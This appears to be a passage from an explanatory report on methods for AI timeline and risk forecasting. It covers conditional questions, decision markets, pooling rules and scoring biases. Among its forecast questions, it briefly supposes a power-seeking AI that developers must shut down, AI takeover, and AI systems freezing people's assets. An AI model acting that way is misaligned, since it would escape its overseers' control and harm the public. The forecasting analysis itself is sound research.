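In a separate study from May 2022 to October 2023, the institute looked for the conditions that would be most informative to forecasters. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. The events had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases given an earlier event. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it didn't.

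The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their view. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives one formula for it, which is equivalent to the expected improvement in the logarithmic score on the extinction question. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 4% chance, and an event with a 20% chance would move this to 12% if it happened and 2% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens would provide 9.6% of the expected improvement from learning the answer to the extinction question itself. For an event that has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would raise the estimate to 90%, the figure would be 1.5%.

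McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two platforms. These were the five highest-scoring questions in each group, as a percentage of the maximum possible value:

| Question | Origin | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is inadequate | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI causes "administrative disempowerment" | Interviews | 3.55% |
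| Revenue from deep learning grows rapidly | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Efforts to align superintelligence succeed | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a long-term bet | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Brain emulation | Platforms | 0.23% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |
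| Governments restrict computing power | Platforms | 0.13% |

"Administrative disempowerment" would include AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For 2050–2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

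The result shows that popular questions are a poor guide to long-term risk, at least for these eight people. It doesn't show that platforms choose questions badly, because people often forecast an event for its own sake. The scores also depend on forecasters' guesses about how they would change their minds, and nobody can check those guesses until the questions begin to resolve.

An event can affect the risk and still have a low score. Restrictions on computing power, for example, might reduce the danger but also be a sign that governments had seen something alarming, and the two effects could cancel out. A similar issue came up when the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study. The study's experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if administrative disempowerment happened as if it didn't. This surprised one reader, since such a warning might frighten governments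 into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a similar group in another study had expected warnings involving many deaths to lower the risk.

### Recent conditional forecasts of AI policy

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also had to guard against attempts to bypass their safety measures and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two policies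 would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. The unconditional forecast of 0.3% could be consistent with the conditional forecast of 1.5% only if the capability had at most a 20% chance of arriving in time. Once it had arrived, the experts' answers implied a forecast of 1.5%, unless they had also changed their minds about how much the test mattered.

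Metaculus has a pair of conditional questions on a policy closer to a pause. Its forecasters expected AI capable of developing AI software on 13 July 2028 if the United States restricted computing power before 2026, and on 10 April 2027 if it didn't. There were no restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. The 15-month gap may understate how much restrictions would delay such AI, since restrictions are more likely when AI is advancing quickly. But only 12 people made a forecast, so the gap could also be noise.

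### Trades that the market reverses

A conditional market applies the same rule to money. If the condition fails, the operator reverses every trade. Suppose a trader pays $60 for 100 contracts, each of which pays $1 if the milestone arrives within five years. The market reverses the trade if a pause comes first. With the same two hazards as before, the trader faces three possibilities:

| What comes first | Chance | Trader receives | Profit |
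|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone | 52% | $100 | $40 |
| A pause | 26% | $60 | $0 |
| Neither within five years | 22% | $0 | −$60 |

The expected profit is about $7. It falls to zero at a price of 70 cents, matching the 70% probability of the milestone given that no pause comes first. As with an annulled question, the chance of a refund affects the trader's expected profit but not the fair price.

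Traders can get the same information without refunds. In his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*, Hanson splits a dollar into contracts, one for each combination of a decision and an outcome. In our example, a contract that pays $1 if the milestone arrives before any pause is worth 52 cents, and one that pays $1 if no pause comes first is worth 74 cents. Dividing 52 by 74 again gives 70%. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends replacing refunds with a single market of this kind.

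### Choosing policies by their prices

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to advise decision-makers. He later extended the idea to a form of government called futarchy, in which voters would choose how to measure the country's welfare and the government would adopt the policies that traders expected to raise it. For example, a government considering a pause in AI development could open one market on the chance of a catastrophe if it paused and another on the chance if it didn't.

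The usual objection is that traders will price in what the government's choice reveals. Suppose the latest AI systems have a 50% chance of being dangerous, and the government will learn the truth from secret tests before it decides:

| Systems | Chance that the government pauses | Catastrophe with a pause | Catastrophe without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90% | 8% | 20% |
| Safe | 10% | 1% | 2% |

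A pause reduces the risk by at least half in both rows. But if the government pauses, traders can infer a 90% chance that the systems are dangerous, so the market for a pause settles at 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 1%, or 7.3%. The market for no pause settles at 3.8%. A government that took the difference between these prices as the effect of pausing would conclude that a pause nearly doubled the risk. If it had chosen by coin toss, the risks would have been 4.5% with a pause and 11% without.

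In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) argues that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision. Suppose traders bet on two coins, and the operator tosses only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. If traders might discover which it is before the market closes, coin B is the better purchase. Its price will rise and the buyer will win if it is the heads coin, but if it is the tails coin, the price will fall and the buyer will get a refund.

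Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran this market and promised to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. In theory, its price should have been close to $1, since a buyer would almost certainly either win or get their money back.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the price was misleading but attributes the bias to information that comes out after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. Consistent with this, Dynomight found that the prices reflected the real chances by the time the market closed. Hanson therefore recommends announcing in advance when the decision will be made and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, a new market can open before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options.

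In the pause example, publishing the test results before trading would solve the problem. Traders would then compare 8% with 20%, or 1% with 2%, and see that a pause helps. This remedy is less convincing for a pause that depends on private talks between two governments, because officials can't publish everything that will influence them. Allowing officials to trade instead would let them profit from decisions they control.

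### Why some proposals use dice

A second problem arises when the government adopts the rule with the highest price. Suppose a market gives safety rule A a 30% chance of preventing a serious accident and rule B a 65% chance, but one trader knows that the true chances are 60% and 70%. The market rewards the trader for improving the Brier score of the forecast for the adopted rule.

An honest trader moves rule A from 30% to 60% and rule B from 65% to 70%. The government adopts rule B, and the expected improvement is (0.70 − 0.65)², or 0.0025. A dishonest trader also moves rule A to 60% but lowers rule B to 55%. The government then adopts rule A, the worse rule, and the expected improvement is (0.60 − 0.30)², or 0.09, which is 36 times as much. The trader loses nothing on the false price for rule B because the operator voids that market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits Othman and Sandholm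 with showing that a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit this way.

The remedy is to give every option some chance of adoption and divide each reward by that chance. Each market's expected reward is then the same as if its option were certain to be adopted. The honest trader expects 0.0925, while the dishonest one expects 0.07 because lowering the forecast for rule B makes it less accurate. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters need only trust that no option has a zero chance. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out a drawback, which is that the government must sometimes adopt a policy that it expects to be worse.

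Randomising also prevents a decision from revealing private information, such as secret test results, because a die roll doesn't depend on it. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a less disruptive version, in which the government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. In the pause example, this raises the price for "no pause" only from 3.8% to 4.5%, because in most cases without a pause the government still saw no need for one. One of Hanson's readers asked whether the market should instead be conditional on the decision having been random, and the example suggests that it should. The risk of catastrophe is 18.2% when a planned pause is randomly rejected and 7.3% when it goes ahead, so the comparison now clearly shows the benefit of pausing.

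However, that market would be void 97.5% of the time, because the government wants to pause in half of all futures and randomly rejects 5% of those pauses. Few governments would agree to have their decision about a possible catastrophe reversed at random. Randomising makes more sense for frequent, smaller decisions, such as which AI systems get an extra inspection.

### Conditions that will probably fail

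A trader whose money earns nothing until the market closes gives up the interest it could have earned in a savings account. *Manifold becomes a battleground* gives the example of a market priced at 50% when the trader believes 80% is right, with a 50% chance that the trade will be void. It argues that correcting the price isn't worthwhile if savings accounts pay 4% a year. But the expected return on the trade would be 30%, compared with 22% from five years of savings, so a trader who didn't mind risk should still buy. The argument is much stronger when the condition is unlikely.

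Suppose a market lasts five years, the true conditional probability is 40%, and the condition has a chance c of being met. Someone who buys at price x gets x back with probability 1 − c, and otherwise receives 40 cents on average. To beat the savings account, the total must be at least 1.217x, so the trader will buy only at a price below 0.40c / (c + 0.217). The same calculation for someone betting against the milestone gives an upper limit. Between the two limits, nobody can profit by correcting the price:

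| Chance that the condition is met | Prices that nobody has a reason to correct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33–51% |
| 50% | 28–58% |
| 20% | 19–71% |
| 5% | 8–89% |

When a condition has a 5% chance of being met, the market price is almost no guide to the true conditional probability of 40%. A platform can fix this by paying interest on deposits, but traders still have little reason to research a question that will probably be void. Splitting the dollar into contracts on combinations of outcomes makes the estimate sensitive to small pricing errors. If a pause has a 5% chance and the milestone has a 40% chance given a pause, a contract that pays a dollar if both happen is worth 2 cents. A one-cent error in that price changes the implied conditional probability to 20% or 60%.

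The prices on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a thinly traded market, are inconsistent in a way that active traders would probably have corrected. The market covers the same AI-caused collapse in population as the study by McCaslin and colleagues and uses four of its conditions. Traders put the chance of collapse at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI before 2050 and 13% if they don't, so the overall chance should be at least 13%. They also put it at 13% if revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall chance should be at most 13%. Apart from rounding, both pairs of prices can be right only if traders are certain that revenue will keep doubling and that no such shutdown will happen.

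Metaculus forecasters do not tie up money, but they too seem to avoid conditional questions. The pair about computing power drew 12 forecasters, compared with 106 for a simple question about US restrictions before 2050 and 144 for one about a US–China agreement to limit AI. A pair on whether developers would pause training over a dangerous capability drew 28. Its parent question was whether, before 2025, a language model would pass a test of its ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Forecasters gave a pause a 3% chance if a model passed and 1% if none did, and Metaculus annulled the 3% forecast. In another pair, 11 people gave a US–China treaty on AI a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale and 5% otherwise, and Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast. The low numbers of forecasters may partly reflect how prominently the site displays these pairs.

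*Replication Markets*, a project in which traders predicted whether scientific findings would replicate, faced the same difficulty because researchers could repeat only a few of the studies. Traders who guessed which studies would be repeated might ignore the rest. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes giving every study a small chance of selection, such as 5%, and multiplying the payoffs by 20 if it is chosen. This restores the average reward for research, though traders would have to accept a small chance of a large payment. The method would not work for a pause or a war, since the operator can't choose those at random.

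### Testing forecasts in simulated worlds

Scores from real questions can't measure how accurate people are about branches that never happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) formally separates forecasts for observable conditions from forecasts for unobservable ones. Researchers can avoid the problem in a simulation by running the same world many times.

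In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested 24 AI models this way. They paused eight games of FreeCiv, a strategy game about competing civilisations, and continued each one 1,000 times. The models read a report on the game and forecast the probability of an event, then learned one true fact about what happened next and forecast again. The correct answer for the second forecast was the share of continuations in which the event happened, counting only those where the fact was true.

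When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five points, the models moved it in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often moved it by the wrong amount, and on average their second forecasts were no better than their first. The average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to missing by about 34 points. A forecaster who started with the true probability without the fact, and didn't change it after learning the fact, would have missed by only about 12 points. Most of the error therefore probably came from misunderstanding the game rather than from misusing the fact.

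The models did better in a simulated epidemic when Lee and colleagues told them that part of the population would receive a vaccine. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. This is some evidence that stating an intervention directly helps, but the vaccine's effect was also easier to work out than the consequences of a fact about a strategy game.

Rare events were harder to forecast. In a city simulator, models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30% for a set of events with a mean probability of 1.5%. Some overestimation was inevitable because the researchers had selected events they knew were rare. Still, a forecaster who similarly overestimates the chance of a pause will give the "if yes" branch too much weight when combining the two conditional forecasts.

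Researchers could run a similar test with people and a timeline model. They would simulate thousands of futures with occasional pauses, describe the model's rules to forecasters, and ask them for the chance of reaching the milestone if a pause comes first. The test would measure how well people reason about an unlikely condition, separately from how much they know about AI.

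## Combining forecasts that rest on different assumptions

Suppose two forecasters answer the same conditional pair. Both give a milestone a 60% chance if there is no pause before the deadline and a 10% chance if there is one. The first puts the chance of a pause at 10% and the second puts it at 50%. Their actual-world probabilities are:

First forecaster: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%

Second forecaster: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

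If both forecasters publish only "60%, assuming no pause", they seem to agree, and their forecasts average 60%, but their actual-world probabilities of 55% and 35% average 45%. Averaging a conditional forecast with an unconditional one is also misleading. If the first forecaster publishes 55%, which allows for a pause, and the second publishes 60%, which assumes no pause, the average is 57.5%. That is higher than either forecaster's actual-world probability, and the second forecaster wrongly appears more confident than the first.

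### Converting to a common probability

Anyone combining forecasts should first record each source's milestone, deadline, publication date and assumption about intervening events, then convert every forecast to the same kind of probability. The actual-world probability is usually the best choice, because most readers want to know what will happen.

For example, suppose a source gives a 70% chance. There is a 20% chance that a competing event comes before the milestone and the deadline, and a further 10% chance that one follows the milestone but still comes before the deadline. The conversion depends on what the source assumed:

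| What the 70% assumes | Conversion | Actual-world probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 70% |
| No competing event comes first | 70% × (1 − 0.20) | 56% |
| Somebody prevents competing events | 70% − q × 20% | 55% |
| No competing event before the deadline | 70% × (1 − 0.30) + 10% | 59% |

Here q, the share of stopped futures that would otherwise have reached the milestone in time, is 75%.

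If a source gives its own estimate of the chance of a competing event, the conversion should use that estimate. Applying a single 30% chance of a pause to both of the forecasters above would give each 45%, which is the right average but removes their disagreement. If a source doesn't state its assumption, it is better to calculate the result under each plausible reading than to guess. Differences in how the milestone is defined need a separate adjustment, and if they are large, it may be better not to combine the forecasts.

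The next step is to combine the probabilities of every outcome. Suppose survey respondents were told to ignore disruptions, a market did not exclude them, and a timeline model assumed no slowdown. For simplicity, suppose also that the disruptions and slowdowns are the same events, are permanent, and have a 20% chance of coming first. q is 50% for the survey and 75% for the model, which predicts faster progress.

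| Source | Published forecast | Milestone first | Competing event first | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 40% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Market | 45% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Timeline model | 70% | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Average | 52% | 43% | 20% | 37% |

Averaging forecasts before converting them to actual-world probabilities can change the result. Suppose one forecaster gives the milestone an 80% chance without a pause and gives a pause a 10% chance, while another gives them 40% and 50%. Both give the milestone a 10% chance with a pause. Their actual-world probabilities are 73% and 25%, which average 49%. Averaging their conditional probabilities and pause probabilities first gives a 60% chance without a pause and a 30% chance of a pause, which combine to 45%. This is too low because the forecaster who considers a pause unlikely also expects faster progress.

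### Why averaging median dates fails

To combine forecasts of when a milestone will arrive, one can repeat this calculation for each year and find the year when the average probability reaches 50%. Averaging the forecasters' median dates is quicker, but it fails if any of them gives the milestone less than a 50% chance of ever happening, since that forecaster has no median date.

Suppose two forecasters both put the milestone's hazard at 0.20 a year, but one puts the hazard of a competing event at 0.10 a year and the other at 0.25. The first forecaster's median date for the milestone is mid-2031. The second has no median date, because their probability that the milestone ever happens is only 44%. If we average median dates, leaving out the second forecaster gives mid-2031, while recording their "never" as 2100 gives about 2066. Averaging the two forecasters' probabilities year by year gives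 a median of August 2033 and a 44% chance that the milestone never happens.

Very late dates cause similar trouble even if everyone names a year. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for when the full automation of labour would have a 50% chance was 70 years away, but the mean was about 784,000 years, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

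Taking the median of the forecasters' medians is safer. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* combines its participants' predictions this way. "Never" can then count as later than any date, and the result is still a year as long as fewer than half of the forecasters answer "never". But the result doesn't include the chance that the milestone never happens. Taking the median probability of each outcome separately doesn't fix this, because those medians may not add up to 100%. For example, if one forecaster gives three outcomes 60%, 10% and 30%, a second gives them 30%, 60% and 10%, and a third gives them 10%, 30% and 60%, each outcome has a median of 30% and the total is 90%.

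### Linear and geometric averages

The averages so far are linear, meaning that they add up the probabilities and divide by the number of forecasters. A geometric average of two forecasts multiplies the probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root. The results usually add up to less than 100%, so one then has to divide each by their total. In this example, the competing event is permanent:

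| | Milestone first | Competing event first | Neither yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 70% | 1% | 29% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Linear average | 50% | 20.5% | 29.5% | 100% |
| Geometric average before rescaling | 45.8% | 6.3% | 29.5% | 81.6% |
| Geometric average after rescaling | 56% | 8% | 36% | 100% |

The geometric average gives much more influence to the first forecaster's 1%. This makes sense if that forecaster has relevant information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a doctoral thesis, gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. One expert has checked the first bed and almost ruled it out, and another has done the same with the second. The geometric average gives the third bed a 95% chance, while the linear average gives it 50%.

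However, a very low probability may reflect an assumption instead of knowledge. A timeline model that assumes no pause effectively gives a pause a probability of zero. If someone enters that zero without converting it, the geometric average will also be zero, whatever the other forecasters think. A related problem kept Adamczewski from applying the geometric method to the AI survey. In almost every year, many of the respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

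Geometric averages also depend on how the outcomes are divided. In the example above, the forecasters give the milestone 70% and 30%. The geometric average is 56% if "competing event first" and "neither yet" are separate outcomes, but 50% if they are merged into "no milestone". The linear average is 50% in both cases.

Calculating a geometric average separately for each deadline creates a more serious problem. Suppose the table above is for five years, and that for ten years the first forecaster gives 72%, 20% and 8%, and the second gives 32%, 50% and 18%. Both now consider the milestone more likely, as they must with a later deadline, but its geometric average falls from 56% to 52%. The probability can't fall, because any future that reaches the milestone within five years has also reached it within ten. The solution is to divide the outcomes by period ("milestone in years 1–5", "milestone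 in years 6–10" and so on), average them all together and rescale once. The milestone then has a 57% chance within five years and 60% within ten.

The geometric method has the advantage of giving the same conditional probability whether one combines the forecasts before or after applying the condition. In the original table, the chance of the milestone given that no competing event comes first is 61% in either order. Linear averaging gives 63% if one combines the forecasts first and 60% if one applies the condition first. *Support for geometric pooling* (2020) makes the related theoretical point that linear averages generally do not match what someone would believe after updating correctly on the forecasts.

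### Which method forecasts better?

The thesis reports that geometric averaging typically does better than linear averaging on real forecasts. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric average was slightly more accurate, with a mean Brier score of 0.116 compared with 0.122 for the linear average (lower is better).

Recent studies find less difference between linear and geometric averaging. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined the forecasts of 1,121 pairs of AI models. The linear average was at least as accurate as both members of the pair in 66% of cases, compared with 61% for the geometric average. Choosing weights based on the models' earlier forecasts mattered much more, raising these figures to 96% and 91%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also finds that the geometric method does not consistently beat the linear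 one. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which combined up to thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments, the median generally did better than the mean.

These results mostly concern yes-or-no questions and offer little guidance when a competing event is a third possible outcome. For such questions, the choice of pooling rule depends more on why the sources disagree. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that linear averaging is correct when the forecasts describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. AI timeline models often fit this description because they rest on incompatible assumptions about what drives progress. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites evidence that linear averaging can also improve calibration when individual forecasters are overconfident.

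When forecasters have independent evidence, the right combined forecast may be more extreme than any of their individual forecasts. In the thesis's example, two experts forecast the toss of a coin whose bias could be anything. Each has seen one earlier toss land heads, and so gives heads a two-thirds chance. If they saw the same toss, the right combined forecast is still two-thirds, but if they saw different tosses, it is three-quarters. AI forecasters rely heavily on the same benchmarks and company announcements, so they are more like experts who saw the same toss.

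The linear average is a better default than the geometric average for combining timelines with competing events, because it can't produce a cumulative probability that falls over time and doesn't depend on how one groups the outcomes. The geometric average is worth calculating as a check if all the forecasters considered every outcome and none gave a probability close to zero merely by assumption.

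### Checking that the parts match the total

By the law of total probability, a forecaster's overall probability must equal the sum of their probabilities for each case, weighted by the chance of that case. One forecaster used this to check a rough estimate of 50% for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The forecast, posted on an online forum, gave a separate risk for each period in which general AI might arrive:

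| Arrival of general AI | Chance of arrival then | Risk of catastrophe if so | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

The total matches the original estimate, but the chances of arrival add up to 100%, which assumes that general AI eventually arrives. If 10 of the 38 percentage points for "after 2060" belong to "never", the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI falls to 46%. If general AI never arrives because of some other existential catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, the total risk of existential catastrophe rises to 56%.

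The same table can reveal a missing case. The lowest risk in the table is 45%, so anyone who accepts those risks but gives a total risk of 40% must think there is at least an 11% chance that general AI never arrives.

A similar check can uncover an unstated probability. One group of forecasters gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, and general AI a 73% chance by 2100 without that condition. If the two definitions are equivalent and "barring" means "given that none comes first", then 81% × (1 − F₂) = 73%, where F₂ is the chance that a catastrophe comes first. F₂ is therefore about 10%. A negative or implausibly high figure would have suggested that the forecasters had different milestones in mind or had answered inconsistently.

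### Adding separate risks

The chance of at least one catastrophe is usually less than the sum of separate forecasts for each type, because the sum includes futures with two catastrophes twice and those with three catastrophes three times. If forecasters give three catastrophes a 40%, 35% and 30% chance of happening by some date, the sum is 105%. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.70, or 73%. The error is minor for small risks. Risks of 5%, 3% and 2% add up to 10%, compared with a 9.7% chance of at least one if they are independent.

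Catastrophes often share causes, which makes them more likely to happen together. Tammet and colleagues give a formula that we can apply to two dangers that both require advanced AI, such as a takeover by AI systems and human misuse of AI. If c₁ and c₂ are the overall chances of the two dangers, and s is the chance that advanced AI arrives, the chance of at least one is:

c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂ / s

If advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and the overall chances are 20% for a takeover and 10% for misuse, the chance of at least one is 26%. This assumes that both dangers require advanced AI and are independent once it exists. Adding the two chances gives 30%, and treating the dangers as fully independent gives 28%. Without information about how they are related, we can only say that the chance of at least one is between 20% and 30%.

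We can add the forecasts if each one is the chance that a particular catastrophe comes before all the others. Only one can come first, so the sum doesn't count any future twice. Most forecasters of individual catastrophes either ignore the others or don't specify how they treat them. Anyone building the "competing event first" column from several published risks therefore also has to convert each risk into the chance that its catastrophe comes first.

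### What published collections leave out

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed ten AI timelines, using figures from 2023 or earlier. It combined five models with a linear average and five sets of judgements with a geometric average of odds. It used a linear average for the models because of the law of total probability, treating each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions were correct. Three of the five models had medians after 2100, so Epoch AI could not have averaged the median dates precisely. It averaged the models' probabilities at each date, which gave a 54% chance by 2100 and a median of 2089.

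Epoch AI warns that the sources define advanced AI differently, but does not record what each assumes about catastrophes or restrictions. It describes the five models without mentioning any allowance for either. If competing events would prevent the milestone in a fifth of the futures that would otherwise reach it by 2100, the 54% probability of reaching it by then falls to 43%, and the median moves beyond 2100.

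The judgements also rest on different assumptions. Researchers in one survey were told to ignore disruptions, but forecasters answering a Metaculus question were not. Epoch AI gave the survey only 8% of the weight, so adjusting it to allow for disruptions would hardly change the combined forecast.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares five groups of forecasters. Its table lists each group's definition, strengths and weaknesses, but not its assumptions about intervening events.

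Adamczewski combines the 2023 survey's forecasts for machines that can do every task and for the full automation of labour, and gets a median date of 2073. Only the first question had the clause about disruption, so the combined date mixes forecasts of different milestones made under different assumptions.

Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. The answers would supply some of the numbers needed to convert forecasts from one set of assumptions to another. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about factors that could block general AI by 2040. A collection that listed such estimates next to each timeline would let readers convert the forecasts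 themselves.

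## Scoring forecasts that are cut short or never settled

Anyone who wants to give better forecasters more weight needs a record of their accuracy. With long-range AI questions, that record can mislead for years because a question such as "Will an AI system reach the milestone by 2036?" can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline, but usually can't resolve No until the deadline.

### Why the early answers are nearly all Yes

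Suppose a platform opens 100 unrelated questions of this kind, each with a ten-year deadline and a hazard of 0.1 a year. A forecaster who knows the hazard gives each one a probability of 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, and about 63 will end in Yes. After two years only about 18 have settled, all as Yes. If only the settled questions are scored, this forecaster looks far too cautious, because events forecast at 63% have happened every time.

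Exaggeration looks good at this stage:

| Forecast on every question | Average Brier score after two years | Average Brier score after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The forecaster who said 90% has the better (lower) score until the 37 or so answers of No arrive together at the deadline.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) measured this bias on Metaculus. Of 2,018 yes-or-no questions that had settled by August 2024, only 35 (1.7%) had deadlines still to come. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent, relative to the forecasts, than leaving them out, which is a noticeable shift from so few questions. The bias would be much larger in a collection made up mostly of long-range AI questions.

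Leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already settled, corrects the bias. According to Lehmann, Metaculus adjusts its public track record for the bias. With this correction, however, a set of questions about 2036 cannot be scored until 2036. A better method is to ask for a probability for each year from the start. The forecaster in the example would give 18% for the first two years, and after two years the platform could score that forecast on all 100 questions, of which about 18 would have the answer Yes and 82 the answer No.

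Competing events can hide the bias. If the milestone's hazard is 0.20, the competing hazard is 0.10, and staff settle a question as No as soon as a competing event happens, the correct ten-year forecast is again 63%. About 67% of the early answers are Yes, which is close enough to 63% that the early record looks almost right.

### Impatient forecasters

Early settlement can also change what forecasters report. Suppose a forecaster receives each score as soon as the question settles, and discounts later scores at 10% a year. On a ten-year question with a hazard of 0.1 a year, the Yes outcomes have a discounted weight of 0.43 and the No outcome has a weight of 0.14, because the question can settle No only at the end of the ten years. The best report under the Brier score is 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.14), or 76%, although the forecaster believes the probability of Yes is 63%.

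Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, looked for this effect among 202 active Metaculus users. They compared 775 fixed-date questions, such as those about elections, with 798 that could settle early only as Yes. To avoid the bias in early records, they used only questions whose deadlines had passed. They estimate that an event with a 30% chance receives an average forecast of 32.9% if its date is fixed and 36.4% if it can happen early. For an event with a 70% chance, the averages are about 70% and 79%.

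Hoga and Lehmann attribute the gap to impatience and not to a general tendency to expect too much change. Their main evidence is a small set of questions on which an early event would mean No, where the forecasts were too low. But people who expect too much change would make the same mistake on those questions, so the data fit both explanations. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also found that forecasters overestimated the chance of a Yes, and more so at longer horizons, which again fits both. Most of the forecasts that Hoga and Lehmann studied looked less than a year ahead, and they expect the distortion to be larger for long-range questions.

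A platform could reward later scores more, correct the forecasts afterwards or stop rewarding forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann prefer to withhold every score until a fixed date. This removes the advantage of an early Yes but does little to motivate a forecaster who doesn't care about 2036 at all.

Averaging daily scores over the time a question is open can create a much stronger incentive to overstate the chance of an early event. Suppose an announcement has a 1% chance of coming on the first day, and otherwise the question stays open for 100 days and resolves No. The first day's forecast determines the whole score if the announcement comes that day, but only a hundredth of the score otherwise. The forecast with the best expected score for that day is therefore 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099), or about 50%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a case, on a platform like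 Good Judgment Open, in which forecasters would do best to enter 100% for something they consider 1% likely.

### When some of the answers are missing

Sometimes a question becomes impossible to settle. Suppose a forecaster gives AI systems a 40% chance of passing each of ten tests within two years. Systems pass two of the tests in the first year. Four of the other eight tests then close because their organisers run out of money. Systems pass one of the remaining four in the second year.

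Leaving out the closed tests gives a pass rate of 3 in 6, or 50%, but puts too much weight on the early passes. Counting them as failures gives 3 in 10, or 30%, but ignores the chance that systems would have passed some of them. In 1999 the statistician Erika Graf and colleagues adapted the Brier score for this problem. Their method uses the cases still under observation to represent those that were lost.

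Let p be the forecast, τ the deadline, and G(t) the chance that a test is still running at time t. Each test then contributes:

- (1 − p)² / G(t) if a system passes it at time t, before the deadline
- p² / G(τ) if it is still running at the deadline and no system has passed it
- 0 if it closes before either of these

Dividing by G(t) is called inverse probability of censoring weighting. In the example, G is 1 during the first year and 4/8, or 0.5, during the second:

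| What happened | Tests | Weight of each | Total contribution for a 40% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in year 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Passed in year 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Not passed by the end of year 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 × 0.16 = 0.96 |
| Closed after year 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.40, and dividing by all ten tests gives a score of 0.24. The weights make the ten tests count as four passes and six failures, so a forecaster who must give every test the same probability scores best with 40%.

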